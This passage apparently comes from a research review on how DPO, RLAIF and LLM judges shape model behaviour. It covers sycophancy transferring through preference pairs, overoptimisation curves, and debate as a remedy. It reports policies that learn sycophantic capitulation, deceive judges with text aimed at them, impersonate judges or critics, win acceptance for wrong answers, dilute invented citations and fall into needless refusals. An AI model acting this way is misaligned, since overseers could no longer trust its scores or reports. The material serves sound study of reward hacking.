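That behaviour is called sycophantic agreement, and Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, traced it through the training of OLMo 3 7B. They asked a model 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, then challenged each answer with a message such as "Are you sure?" or "That's wrong! Try again." None of the 11 challenges they used named another answer. The sycophancy rate is the share of correct answers that the model changed to wrong ones. The questions were fairly easy, since all 49 models in the study could answer all of them correctly.

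The rate more than doubled during DPO, from 12.5% to 31.6%, and reinforcement learning afterwards left it at 33.0%. To find the source, the researchers retrained the supervised model on parts of the data:

| Training after the supervised stage | Sycophancy rate |
|---|---|
| None | 12.5% |
| DPO on the judged pairs | 21.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning on all the chosen answers | 21.3% |
| DPO on the full mix | 31.6% |
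| DPO on the delta pairs | 38.1% |
| DPO on the delta pairs with labels reversed | 0.6% |

The paper reports 35% for the delta pairs in its text but 38.1% in its full results. Reversing the labels nearly eliminated the behaviour, so neither the prompts nor DPO itself can have caused it. Supervised fine-tuning on the same chosen answers produced less than half the increase that the full mix did. Six other preference losses, including IPO, KTO and SimPO, produced rates between 32% and 45%.

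Reversing the labels did not solve the problem. It trained the student to prefer the answers of a very small model, and the student's accuracy on all of MMLU fell to 39.3%, compared with 57.7% for the original labels. Part of that drop came from long answers that were cut off before naming a choice.

### What the pairs contained

Nothing in the data seemed to teach the model to give in to users. Only 4% of the examples had more than one turn, and a search found 11 in which the user corrected a fact. In those 11, both answers complied with the user's request, and the chosen one was simply better written.

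The researchers also had Claude Sonnet 5 check every pair for agreement with the user more generally. It found agreement in 5.9% of chosen answers and 6.4% of rejected ones. When only one answer in a pair endorsed a user's false belief, it was the chosen answer just 10.6% of the time. A reader of these pairs would reasonably have expected training on them to make a model less sycophantic.

Removing the worst examples didn't reduce sycophancy either, even when Blank and colleagues removed as many as 60,000 preference pairs. They chose the pairs by comparing the model's internal activations before and after DPO, then finding the pairs that pushed in the same direction as the change. In earlier work, removing 30,000 pairs chosen this way had reduced another unwanted behaviour by 63%.

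The rate depended instead on how many pairs the student saw. With random samples of the delta pairs, the rate was 14.3% after 10,000 pairs, 27.3% after 50,000 and 33.0% after 100,000. Many pairs across the whole set each appear to contribute a little to the tendency, so no small group of examples accounts for it.

### Can the teachers' rates predict the student's?

Blank and colleagues think the student learned the difference between its two teachers. If one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one, the reward that best fits the labels is the log of the ratio of the probabilities the two models assign to an answer. For sycophancy, meaning giving in under pressure, this is roughly the log-ratio of the rates at which the two models give in. Qwen3 32B's rate was 13.6% and Qwen3 0.6B's was 0.6%, a ratio of more than 20 and a log-ratio of about 3.1. The student eventually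 gave in more often than either teacher, and may have overshot here as it did with the bold headings.

The researchers tested this with 15 more pairs of teachers from the Qwen3, OLMo 2 and Llama 3 families. The log-ratio of the teachers' rates predicted the student's rate well, with an R² of 0.76 (1 is a perfect fit).

The prediction depends heavily on Qwen3 0.6B, a very small model with by far the lowest rate. It is in six of the 16 pairs, counting the original. Those pairs produced two of the three highest student rates when it wrote the rejected answers, and the three lowest when it wrote the chosen ones. Without these six pairs, the published rates give an R² of only about 0.2.

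One of the remaining comparisons supports the explanation, and another conflicts with it. OLMo 2 32B gave in less often than OLMo 2 7B, and a student trained to prefer the larger model's answers gave in 11.9% of the time, compared with 17.9% when the labels were reversed. So the student gave in more often when it was trained to prefer the more sycophantic model, even though that model was smaller. Qwen3 14B also gave in slightly less often than Qwen3 4B (5.3% against 6.7%), but the student trained to prefer the larger model's answers gave in 24.5% of the time, compared with 6.6% when the labels were reversed. Some other difference between large and small models must have contributed.

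DPO made OLMo 3 7B much more likely to give in to vague objections. When the user named a specific wrong answer, the model already gave in 97.5% of the time before DPO, which left almost no room for an increase, and the rate afterwards was 96.7%.

Several challenges also told the model to correct itself, so a model might change its answer because it had become better at following instructions. Tülu 3 is evidence against this as the main cause. Its DPO stage raised its IFEval score by nine points, but its sycophancy rate fell from 11.4% to 7.0%. When Blank and colleagues replaced Tülu 3's answers with those of Qwen3 32B and 0.6B and repeated the DPO stage, the rate rose to 27.0%. The prompts and the starting model were the same, so the increase came from the new pairs.

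### What the judge adds

The cleanest test of what the judge contributes is in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, which compares GPT-4o's labels with a rule that always prefers the larger model's answer, using the same answers from Qwen 2.5 3B and 1.5B. GPT-4o's labels matched the size rule in 80.5% of cases. The student model averaged 62.9 when trained on GPT-4o's labels and 63.4 when trained with the size rule. GPT-4o's labels did better on TruthfulQA, at 62.4 against 57.7, which suggests that a judge can pick out some truthful answers that the size rule misses. On the other benchmarks taken together, GPT-4o's labels gave no improvement over the size rule.

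The judge's contribution is harder to measure when the answers come from many models. Curci and colleagues tested how much variety helps without a judge. They sorted nine models into three tiers by their scores on mathematics, instructions and coding, then paired answers from different tiers. This raised the average gain from 0.55 to 1.45 points for Qwen2 1.5B and from 0.82 to 2.00 for Gemma 2 2B. Judged data had given these two models gains of 3.18 and 3.83. The improvement from variety was small for Qwen1.5 4B, and there was none for Mistral 7B. Variety therefore accounts for part of the advantage of judged data. The rest may come from the judge, but the nine models were not exactly the ones used to produce the judged data, and the tiers were a crude substitute for reading the answers.

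Judged pairs also passed on less sycophancy than delta pairs, for both OLMo 3 and Tülu 3. Blank and colleagues attribute this mainly to the variety of models, since chosen answers from a pool are less likely to have an extreme rate of sycophancy than those from a single large model. A judge could also help by sometimes preferring the weaker model's answer, which makes the label depend less on which model wrote the answer. Relabelling the Qwen3 32B and 0.6B pairs with a judge and measuring the student's sycophancy would show how much that contributes, but neither group tried this.

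The evidence so far suggests that a small student model learns mostly from differences between the models that wrote its data. The judge has some influence over which differences matter, but it sees only one pair of answers at a time, and Claude Sonnet 5's audit suggests that even a strong judge would have missed this problem. Blank and colleagues recommend choosing answer models with similar sycophancy rates, but this requires measuring those rates before generating any data and covers only the traits a developer has thought to test. OLMo 3's length filter is similarly limited because it controls only for differences in length.

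## What happens when a model is trained to please its judge

Blank and colleagues traced a habit to pairs that already existed when training began. Reinforcement learning adds a feedback loop, because the judge scores whatever the policy currently writes. If the judge overrates some kind of answer, training rewards the policy whenever it produces one, and the policy produces more of them. The result is judge hacking, in which training exploits the judge's errors to raise the judge's scores without a matching gain on an independent measure. Researchers first measured the effect with reward models, before developers widely used LLM judges as rewards.

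### The overoptimisation curve

Researchers need a second, more trustworthy measure of quality to show that a policy has gone wrong, but paying people to rate answers at every stage of training is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2023) avoided that expense by using a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human labellers. They trained other reward models, called proxies, on the gold model's labels for pairs of answers. They then optimised policies against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model.

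In these experiments, which came out as a preprint in 2022, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first and later fell. The researchers measured how far a policy had moved by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the initial one. For reinforcement learning, the gold score followed this curve:

R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

The starting score is set to zero. The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and the amount of data it was trained on. (This β is unrelated to the weight of the KL penalty.) Roughly, α sets how fast the policy improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement.

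If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the gold score is 1.00 at a KL divergence of 1 and peaks at 1.36 when the divergence reaches 7.4. It falls to 0.98 by a divergence of 25 and returns to zero at about 55. The policy is then no better than before training, although its proxy score may still be climbing. Under the formula, the gold score returns to zero at e² (about 7.4) times the divergence at the peak, whatever the constants.

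Lowering β slightly, from 0.5 to 0.4, moves the peak from a divergence of 7.4 to 20 and raises the best gold score to 1.79. A somewhat better reward model can therefore support much more training, but a developer who has only the proxy can't tell where the peak is.

Gao and colleagues found that, at a given distance from the starting policy, a KL penalty raised the proxy score but did not measurably improve the gold score. In their setting, the penalty seems to have done little that stopping training earlier would not. Larger policies gained less from training, but they reached their best gold score at a similar distance and ended with a similar gap between the two scores. That result comes from only two policy sizes, and the researchers noted that it contradicted other internal findings.

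*Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) added the amount of preference data to the formula. In tests with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, the formula explained 97–99% of the variation in the results. More comparisons make the proxy more accurate, which allows more optimisation before the gold score stalls or falls.

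These designs give the proxy an easier task than real training does. The gold model both labels the data and grades the policy, so any mistakes in the proxy come from limited data or limited capacity. Labels from an LLM judge also carry the judge's systematic errors.

### DPO follows the same curve

Rafailov and colleagues had suspected overoptimisation in their original DPO experiments. A follow-up, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024), indicates that DPO and related methods do overoptimise. DPO has no separate proxy score, so the researchers plotted how often GPT-4 preferred the policy's answers to those in the dataset. The curve from reinforcement learning fitted these win rates well, with half the typical error of a quadratic.

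A policy trained with DPO on a fixed dataset never receives a score for a new answer, so it can't discover an exploit by trial and error. But it can still extend a pattern in the preference pairs too far. One model, for example, learned to put nearly every word in a bold heading.

Correcting the loss for answer length changed the trade-off between win rate and distance from the reference model, but did not stop the overoptimisation and may have made it worse. Rafailov and colleagues also found that smaller models, and models that had to stay close to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length, which is a particular concern for developers of small open models. The win rates were judged by GPT-4, whose preferences can differ from people's, so win rates judged by people might peak at a different point.

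### Judges that score every answer

Lee and colleagues had already used PaLM 2 directly as the source of reward in 2023. The approach became more attractive after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers produced strong reasoning models in mathematics. Developers wanted similar gains on tasks such as writing or advice, where no program can check the result. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) cite two earlier studies in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The first, from 2024, used reasoning models as judges for safety training. The second, from 2025, found that a reasoning judge worked better than a rule-based checker on general reasoning questions.

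Like Lee and colleagues, Liu and colleagues use expected scores to separate answers that would otherwise get the same whole number. But GRPO divides each score's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so scores of 7.03, 7.02, 7.01 and 7.00 produce the same update as scores of 8, 7, 6 and 5. Once a policy's answers are all about equally good, a small but consistent bias in the judge can affect training as strongly as a real difference in quality did earlier.

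With group win rates, the judge compares each answer with the others in its group instead of giving it an absolute score. An answer's reward is the share of comparisons it wins, so one that beats five of seven others gets 0.71. Since every win is another answer's loss, the group's average reward never changes, and the developer can't use it to follow progress. Liu and colleagues therefore tracked their policy by comparing its answers with GPT-4o's.

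A rubric turns one overall judgement into several narrower ones. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the reward can be the weighted share of criteria that the answer meets. Suppose a rubric for a medical question gives 5 points for naming the right drug, 3 for stating the dose and its daily limit, and 2 for advising when to see a doctor. An answer that names the drug and gives the advice but leaves out the dose scores 7 out of 10, so its reward is 0.7.

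The judge can still be wrong about each criterion. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* examined policies trained on medical and science questions and checked them with three frontier judges from different model families. Weak training judges produced large gains in reward that the three judges did not confirm. The policies often got credit for meeting only part of a compound criterion, as if an answer in the example above got credit for stating the dose without the daily limit. The rubric can also be at fault, since even strong judges that followed it sometimes favoured answers that judges without a rubric rated worse overall.

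Scoring every sampled answer takes a lot of compute. When Liu and colleagues trained with reasoning judges, they used 32 A100 GPUs for the policy and another 32 for the judge. The 1,200 steps took about 120 hours, or nearly 7,700 GPU-hours, half of them for judging. Their most thorough judge wrote about 980 tokens of reasoning per score. Group win rates required even more compute, because eight answers make 28 pairs, and training took roughly six times as long on the same hardware. *AgentTune* (2026), a toolkit for training agents, recommends against calling a commercial judge for every answer during GRPO, on the grounds that it adds a long delay for little gain in signal. It offers a small text classifier instead.

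### A language model as the gold standard

Liu and colleagues adapted the gold-standard design to LLM judges. The gold judge was gpt-oss-120b, an open reasoning model from OpenAI, which rated answers from 0 to 9. The researchers used its ratings of about 164,000 answers to Tülu 3 prompts to train smaller judges, starting from Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters.

Some of the small judges learned to output a score directly. The reasoning judges first learned to reproduce both the gold judge's written reasoning and its score. They then went through GRPO, with a reward that depended on the squared error:

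reward = 1 − (predicted score − gold score)² / 81

A judge that predicts 7 when the gold score is 8 gets 0.99, and one that predicts 2 gets 0.56. This second stage mainly taught the judges to finish in the right format, reducing malformed outputs from 5–10% to less than 1%.

The researchers used each judge to train three policies: Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 4B. All three started as finished chat models, and their training prompts were new to the judges. At intervals during training, both the training judge and the gold judge scored the policies' answers to 1,000 other prompts.

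Policies trained with judges that gave scores without reasoning followed the pattern Gao and colleagues had found. Most eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their own judge. The judges ranged from 1.7 to 14 billion parameters, and at every size, the policies' gold scores all rose for a while and then dropped sharply. A larger judge delayed the drop and usually led to a higher peak.

Liu and colleagues tried two remedies on the 14-billion-parameter judge. With Llama as the policy, they added a KL penalty at four weights between 0.001 and 0.1, but the gold score collapsed every time. They also had the gold judge write a rubric for each prompt, and gave it to the small judge both when training that judge and when using it to train the policy. The rubrics made the small judge more accurate, but the policies still hacked it.

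### What the reasoning judges rewarded

Policies trained with the reasoning judges of four and eight billion parameters again earned almost the maximum score from their own judge, but this time the gold judge gave them high scores too. The scores rose slowly for the first 700 to 1,000 steps and then much faster, which suggested to the researchers that the policies had found an effective strategy.

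After training with the four-billion-parameter judge, the Llama policy's outputs contained text that was aimed at the judge instead of the user and presented a needless refusal as the correct response. The researchers inspected more than 100 outputs and found the same strategy throughout, so the gold judge was wrong to give them high scores.

In early trials, Liu and colleagues had seen answers designed to win high scores, so they had already instructed the judge in its prompt to score such answers very poorly. They then rewrote the prompt several times to target this strategy, but gpt-oss-120b still failed to detect it.

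The strategy also worked on another judge, GPT-4.1, which is used in the Arena-Hard-V2 benchmark. GPT-4.1 compares each model's answers with those of Gemini 2.0 Flash on creative writing and with those of OpenAI's o3-mini on hard prompts. The researchers also trained a Llama policy with a reasoning judge that compared pairs of answers, and this policy learned to deceive GPT-4.1 too. The table gives win rates after the benchmark's correction for style.

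| Model | Creative writing | Hard prompts |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 92.4% | 86.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with pairwise reasoning judge | 90.8% | 86.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained with scoring reasoning judge | 89.6% | 39.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 85.2% | 55.9% |
| GPT-4.1 | 78.6% | 60.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 47.2% | 27.4% |

An eight-billion-parameter model that often failed to do the task thus ranked above several of the strongest models of 2025. Without the style correction, the policy trained with the pairwise judge won 99.2% of the creative-writing comparisons.

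This evidence has limits. The researchers describe the Llama policies' outputs in detail, but the two Qwen policies did not do as well on Arena-Hard, so it is less clear what they learned. The two judges the strategy worked on, gpt-oss-120b and GPT-4.1, both come from OpenAI and may share weaknesses. Liu and colleagues chose GPT-4.1 over Gemini 2.5, the benchmark's other standard judge, because its results were easier to reproduce. They don't report whether the same outputs would have worked on Gemini.

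Further experiments show that training the judge to copy the gold judge's reasoning mattered, as did the length of that reasoning. Without this stage, policies hacked the reasoning judges in the ordinary way: their scores from the training judge rose, but their scores from the gold judge were poor. The same happened with a judge trained on reasoning of about 43 tokens. Policies did better when the judge was trained on reasoning of about 200 tokens, though on average they did not match those trained with the longest reasoning. A four-billion-parameter reasoning judge without any special training soon gave its policies higher scores, but their scores from the gold judge showed only limited improvement.

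One explanation, which Liu and colleagues didn't test directly, is that the small judge picked up the gold judge's weaknesses as well as its strengths by closely imitating its reasoning. A judge that imitated only the scores made errors of its own, and the gold judge could detect when the policy exploited them. When the small judge also reasoned like the gold judge, the errors the policy could still exploit were more likely to be ones both judges shared. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (2026), which trains models on trivia questions with a judge's yes or no as the reward, makes a similar claim in its title about what a policy inherits.

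### Convincing wrong answers in mathematics

Writing tasks can only be evaluated by some judge's opinion. School mathematics problems have correct answers, which a researcher can hide from the judge and use to check what the policy learned. Wang (2026) did this with GSM8K problems and 12 policy-judge pairs in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*

The policies were versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The judges had between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters and came from the Qwen, Llama and OLMo families. Each judge received the problem and the proposed solution and had to answer, without any reasoning, whether the final answer was correct. The reward was higher the more strongly the judge's output favoured "Yes". Training used GRPO without a KL penalty, for 150 to 250 steps.

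The judges accepted more and more answers in all 11 pairings where Wang recorded acceptance. Average accuracy on 200 held-out problems never rose by more than four points, about one standard error, in any of the 12 pairings. The table shows results at the start and after 150 steps for five pairings and for two control runs in which a correct answer earned the reward.

| Policy | Source of reward | Answers accepted by the judge | Correct answers |
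|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | OLMo 2 1B | 62% → 100% | 33% → 2% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 57% → 91% | 33% → 25% |
| 0.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 47% → 58% | 33% → 33% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 3B | 69% → 90% | 61% → 59% |
| 1.5B | Qwen2.5 7B | 66% → 78% | 61% → 61% |
| 0.5B | Correct answers | – | 33% → 32% |
| 1.5B | Correct answers | – | 61% → 65% |

In the controls, which rewarded correct answers, the 1.5B policy gained 5.4 points on a larger set of 500 problems (95% interval 1.3 to 9.6), so the judges caused its lack of progress when they supplied the reward. The 0.5B policy gained only 2.2 points (−1.5 to 5.9), so it might not have improved much in 150 steps under any reward. This caveat applies to the run in which acceptance rose from 57% to 91%. The controls did not collapse, so the training recipe can't explain the fall to 2% with the weakest OLMo judge.

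The accepted answers looked like ordinary solutions. In one problem, three children drew 5, 8 and 28 pictures. The 1.5B policy worked out each number correctly, then gave the total as 31 instead of 41, and the 7B judge accepted it. Wang found no sign of special strings or messages to the judge.

After 50 steps of training with the Qwen 3B judge, the accuracy of the 1.5B policy's randomly sampled answers rose by 23 percentage points. The accuracy of its most likely answers, which a user would normally see, rose by only 3.5 points, and the interval around that figure includes zero. Training had mostly made the random samples resemble the answers that were already most likely, so a developer who watched only the training samples could have wrongly thought that the policy was learning mathematics. The same thing happened early in the control runs, so it is a property of short training runs and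 not a sign of hacking.

Zhou had also found that acceptance and correctness diverged when Qwen3 models were trained on their own verdicts. He argues that the weakness is structural, because a judge's verdict on an answer it has just been shown need not depend on whether the answer is correct.

Wang reports that Zhou also found that the errors carried over to judges from other model families, but Wang's own evidence for this is weaker. Wrong answers that had fooled the 3B and 7B Qwen judges partly fooled Llama 3.2 3B too, while those that had fooled the 1.5B judge hardly fooled it.

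### Judge quality or the capability gap

Wang mainly asked what determines how soon and how deeply a policy hacks its judge. One possibility is that it depends on how much stronger the judge is than the policy, so a much stronger judge would be safe. A 2026 paper on debate training by Kenton and colleagues reports that hacking gets worse when the judge is weaker than the policy. The other possibility is that the judge's own quality matters most, regardless of the policy.

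Wang measured judge quality by the chance that the judge gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one, known as the AUC. It is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect judge. For the depth of hacking, he set each judge's threshold so that it accepted 80% of correct answers at the start, and then tracked the wrong answers above that threshold:

fooled fraction = (current share − initial share) / (1 − initial share)

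The Qwen 3B judge at first accepted about 27% of the 0.5B policy's wrong answers, and later accepted 86%. The share it rejected fell by about four fifths.

To separate the explanations, Wang compared two pairings for which they predict different outcomes. The gap in ability between policy and judge was larger for the 0.5B policy and 3B judge than for the 1.5B policy and 7B judge, but the 7B judge was better in absolute terms. If a larger gap protected the judge, the 3B judge's fooled fraction should have risen no faster than the 7B judge's. Instead, it reached 0.3 after 17 steps, compared with 45 for the 7B judge, and later settled at 0.82, compared with 0.41. A second comparison, with different judges, gave a result in the same direction.

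Across all 12 pairings, hacking was less deep when the judge had a higher AUC, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14). The correlation between depth and the capability gap was −0.30, with an interval that includes zero. Neither measure clearly predicted how soon hacking began. With so few pairings, Wang could not formally show that judge quality predicted depth or pace better than the capability gap did.

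The experiment provides little evidence about judges weaker than their policies, because the only judge smaller than its policy solved the problems about as well as the policy did. That judge was fooled no sooner than a larger judge of similar accuracy. But both ended up accepting nearly every wrong answer, so they could hardly differ in how thoroughly they were fooled.

Wang also looked for a measurement that could predict hacking before training starts. He used the first eight pairings to choose the most promising of eight candidates, fixed the prediction in advance, and tested it on three new judges. The chosen measurement ordered two of the three pairs of judges correctly, while plain AUC ordered all three correctly. But a random ranking has a one in six chance of ordering three judges perfectly, so the test was inconclusive.

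The results come from small models, one kind of problem and two to four runs per pairing. Claude Opus 5.5 performed all the computations and wrote the manuscript under Wang's direction, and Wang checked the figures. Gao and colleagues had earlier found less overoptimisation with larger reward models, which also supports the finding that better judges are fooled less deeply.

### Rewards that imitate a judge's criteria

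Some developers avoid the cost of a judge by rewarding features that a judge would probably like. Training on these features can fail in the same way, and the cause is easier to see. *Better Call Reward* (2026) trained a model on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded surface features of legal writing. The reward climbed steadily while accuracy fell from 50.0% to 7.2%. Guessing would be right about half the time, so the model must have mostly stopped giving definite answers. The paper's subtitle calls this behaviour "strategic abstention".

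*Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs* (2026) kept its main rewards for legal accuracy and added one for the share of cited statutes that exist. That reward rose from 0.542 to 0.934, while the score on the legal task went from 0.667 to 0.669. The model had learned to dilute its invented citations with real ones. An answer with three real and three invented statutes scores 0.5, and adding 24 more real ones raises the score to 0.9 without removing any invented ones. The main rewards probably prevented a collapse like the one in the first study, but the extra citations did not improve the model's legal reasoning.

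The essay *When the LLM Judge Is Also a System Component* describes a related problem in evaluating search systems, where the same kind of judgement can rank the documents, filter the training data and produce the leaderboard. A system that imitates the judge will then score well whether or not its users find better documents. This can happen without reinforcement learning, because a developer who keeps whichever version the judge prefers is also optimising against the judge.

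### Why agreement on a test was a poor guide

Before training any policies, Liu and colleagues tested their judges on 738 answers and measured agreement with the gold judge using Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect. The table shows these scores alongside the policies' results.

| Judge | Agreement | Gold scores of the trained policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 0.878 | Rose, then collapsed |
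| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics | 0.897 | Rose, then collapsed |
| 8B, short reasoning | 0.799 | Mostly hacked |
| 8B, medium reasoning | 0.860 | Better, but not consistently high |
| 8B, long reasoning, without copying the gold judge's | 0.860 | Hacked |
| 4B, long reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.859 | High, through deception in the case inspected |
| 8B, long reasoning copied from the gold judge | 0.893 | High |

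The small judge that agreed most with the gold judge was one of those whose policies collapsed. Two judges with almost the same agreement, 0.859 and 0.860, led to opposite gold scores. These figures measured only how closely the small judges matched the gold judge, so they could not show that the gold judge itself could be deceived.

The test answers came from ordinary language models responding to the prompt. Agreement is averaged over these answers, so a rare error barely affects it and may not appear in the test at all. If one answer in 1,000 has a feature that the judge wrongly rewards, a test of 738 answers has a 48% chance of containing no such answer.

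Training can raise that error rate. Suppose the feature adds two points to an answer's reward and the KL penalty has a weight of 0.2. The best policy under the penalised objective multiplies the odds of an answer with the feature by e^(2/0.2), or about 22,000, which raises the share of such answers from one in 1,000 to 96%. The policy must first sample the feature by chance, but in a run with at least 1,000 answers per step, that would happen on average at least once a step.

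A judge's score on a static test still partly predicts how well it resists being fooled. In Wang's experiments, the judges that scored better at the start were usually fooled less. But Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical AUCs with the 0.5B policy, 0.844 and 0.842, while their fooled fractions settled at 0.82 and 0.67. Training a judge to do well on the test may even make its score less predictive. Wang cites a study by Huang and colleagues (2026) in which more accurate verifiers for mathematics were still hacked, especially after fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' fine-tuning raised the agreement of the 14-billion-parameter judge from 0.417 to 0.878, but the policies trained with it still collapsed.

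Retesting the judge during training helps only if the test comes late enough and uses the policy's own answers. Liu and colleagues' reasoning judges showed little sign of trouble for hundreds of steps, and a developer who stopped at step 600 would have seen the gold score improving slowly. The score then rose sharply, and anyone who didn't read the answers would have taken this for success.

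## Ways to keep a judge reliable during training

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of three parts:

score = true reward + bias + noise

Under this definition, hacking occurs when the average bias grows during training. Suppose the judge gives answers early in training an average score of 7, of which 6 is true quality and 1 comes from a bias towards confident language. If later answers average 8, of which 5 is quality and 3 is bias, the score has risen while quality has fallen.

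Developers can show the judge more evidence, correct its labels, change the judge, or limit how far they optimise the policy against it. Researchers have trained policies to test at least one remedy of each kind. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, larger judges only delayed hacking, and neither rubrics nor KL penalties prevented it.

### Adding a critic

In 2018, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed training models to argue against each other in front of a judge, who might recognise a flaw more easily once an opponent had pointed it out. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first case in which training models to debate made a judge more accurate. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), Kenton, Janzer and colleagues tested whether debate could stop a policy from hacking its judge.

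The researchers, from Google DeepMind, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition-style mathematics questions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which they kept frozen. On its own, the judge could solve 66.7% of the held-out questions. The policy started slightly below that level but soon overtook it, as a new model might overtake an older one that supervises its training. Each debate had four steps:

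1. The policy, acting as the generator, writes a solution.
2. The same policy, with a different prompt, acts as the critic and argues against the solution.
3. The judge reads both and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct.
4. The generator's reward is the share of votes in its favour, and the critic gets the rest. If six votes favour the generator, it gets 0.75 and the critic gets 0.25.

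About half of each batch trained the policy as a generator, and the rest trained it as a critic. In both roles, the policy could reason privately before writing the text the judge saw. The researchers used the correct answers only to measure the results, except in a comparison run where correct answers supplied the reward.

Peak accuracy on held-out questions was 72.6% when the judge saw only the solution, 74.7% with debate, and 77.3% when the reward was based on known correct answers. Debate therefore closed 45% of the gap between the solution-only judge and the correct-answer reward. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had a higher peak than the solution-only judge at 99.9%, but they acknowledge that this is overconfident because the calculation treats several answers to one question as independent.

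Debate helped more after accuracy had peaked. Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy fell. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of solutions contained text impersonating the judge or a critic, and later nearly all did. The judge's replies shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. With debate, accuracy stayed near its peak and the late solutions contained no such impersonating text, though some still relied on shortcuts or declared the problem flawed.

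The researchers tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to correctness. If 75% of solutions are correct, a judge that accepts almost everything is right about 75% of the time, but its coefficient is close to 0. The coefficient fell steadily without a critic and stayed stable for much longer with one.

Kenton and colleagues could compare each run at its best point, but a developer who has only the judge's scores might not stop the run that had no critic until long after its accuracy had fallen. The stopping point matters much less for a method whose accuracy doesn't fall.

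### Why critiques needed a word limit

The judge favoured longer text, so in early runs without a length limit the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every question. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, report that the generator's accuracy then collapsed. The researchers therefore told the critic to stay within 50, 100 or 150 words and reduced its reward in proportion to any excess. All three limits gave similar results, but 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle error.

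The critic still didn't become honest. One prompt told it to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded for getting solutions rejected, and late in training it rarely did so. It pointed out real gaps, but it also quibbled over wording and demanded rejection in capital letters. Brown-Cohen and Kenton accept that the critic may lie, because a developer would keep only the generator's first answer after training. They are less comfortable with the quibbling and the demands, since a limit that prevents them may also block useful criticism.

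The judge may also limit what a good critic can achieve. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used correct answers to train a critic on solutions from a frozen model. The critic learned to tell right solutions from wrong ones reasonably well, but it was slow to learn to convince the judge of the correct verdict.

Letting the generator reply a second time, to answer the critique, helped when the judge was weak. To weaken the judge, the researchers turned off its reasoning and limited its replies to fewer than 50 words. Accuracy then held up best with the second reply, and nearly matched that of ordinary debate with the normal judge. With the normal judge, the second reply made no difference. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026) also found no benefit from rebuttals, but its critic could agree with the solution, and the experiment did not involve training.

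Debate is slower than training with a judge alone. Kenton and colleagues used a quarter of the usual learning rate to keep the two roles stable, and only half of each batch went towards improving the solutions. But simpler changes did worse. Having the judge choose between two solutions led to faster hacking, and asking for numbered steps lowered peak accuracy. Using a frozen critic or allowing draws gave results similar to or worse than having no critic.

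Some researchers conclude that the critic has to be trained alongside the generator, but a study they cite makes this less certain. Gould and colleagues (2026) simulated training by selecting the best of several outputs, and found that adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic added little.

### When the critic hacked the judge

Wells and colleagues (2026) had a more mixed result with similar debates. They used Qwen3-30B-A3B as both generator and critic on the harder questions in the MATH benchmark, with Llama 3.1 8B as the judge. The generator's accuracy rose to a level between those reached by training without a critic and by training on correct answers. These results came from a single random seed.

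In the version that gave the critic a second turn, however, the judge's verdicts became much less accurate after the first 50 steps. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in emotive language, sometimes after agreeing with it, and the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The same happened more gradually when Qwen3-30B-A3B was the judge.

The generator's accuracy can rise even when the judge is failing, because training compares solutions to the same question. Suppose the judge rejects 80% of correct solutions and 95% of wrong ones. Correct solutions then receive an average reward of 0.20 and wrong ones 0.05, so training still favours the correct ones. If the critic became so persuasive that the judge rejected everything, the generator would learn nothing.

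Kenton and colleagues point to the difficulty of the task. They think Wells and colleagues limited Qwen's reasoning to 768 tokens because it could already solve most of the MATH questions. Their own questions left more room for improvement, and their judge was more capable. Long critiques are another plausible cause, because Kenton and colleagues' critic also overwhelmed the judge until they limited it to 150 words. Speaking last can't be the whole explanation, since the critic also spoke last in their main experiment. Neither group tested these explanations against each other.

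### Evidence from outside the debate

A judge can also check an answer against something the policy did not write. Li and colleagues did this in HRLAIF by giving the judge reference solutions. For agents that operate software, the survey *Reinforcement Learning in GUI Agents* (2026) describes ProRe, in which the evaluator runs checks in the live environment instead of relying on a log of the agent's actions. The survey reports more accurate rewards and more successful agents. SmartSnap trains the agent to collect screenshots that show it has finished the task. This gives the judge less to review, but the agent chooses which evidence the judge sees.

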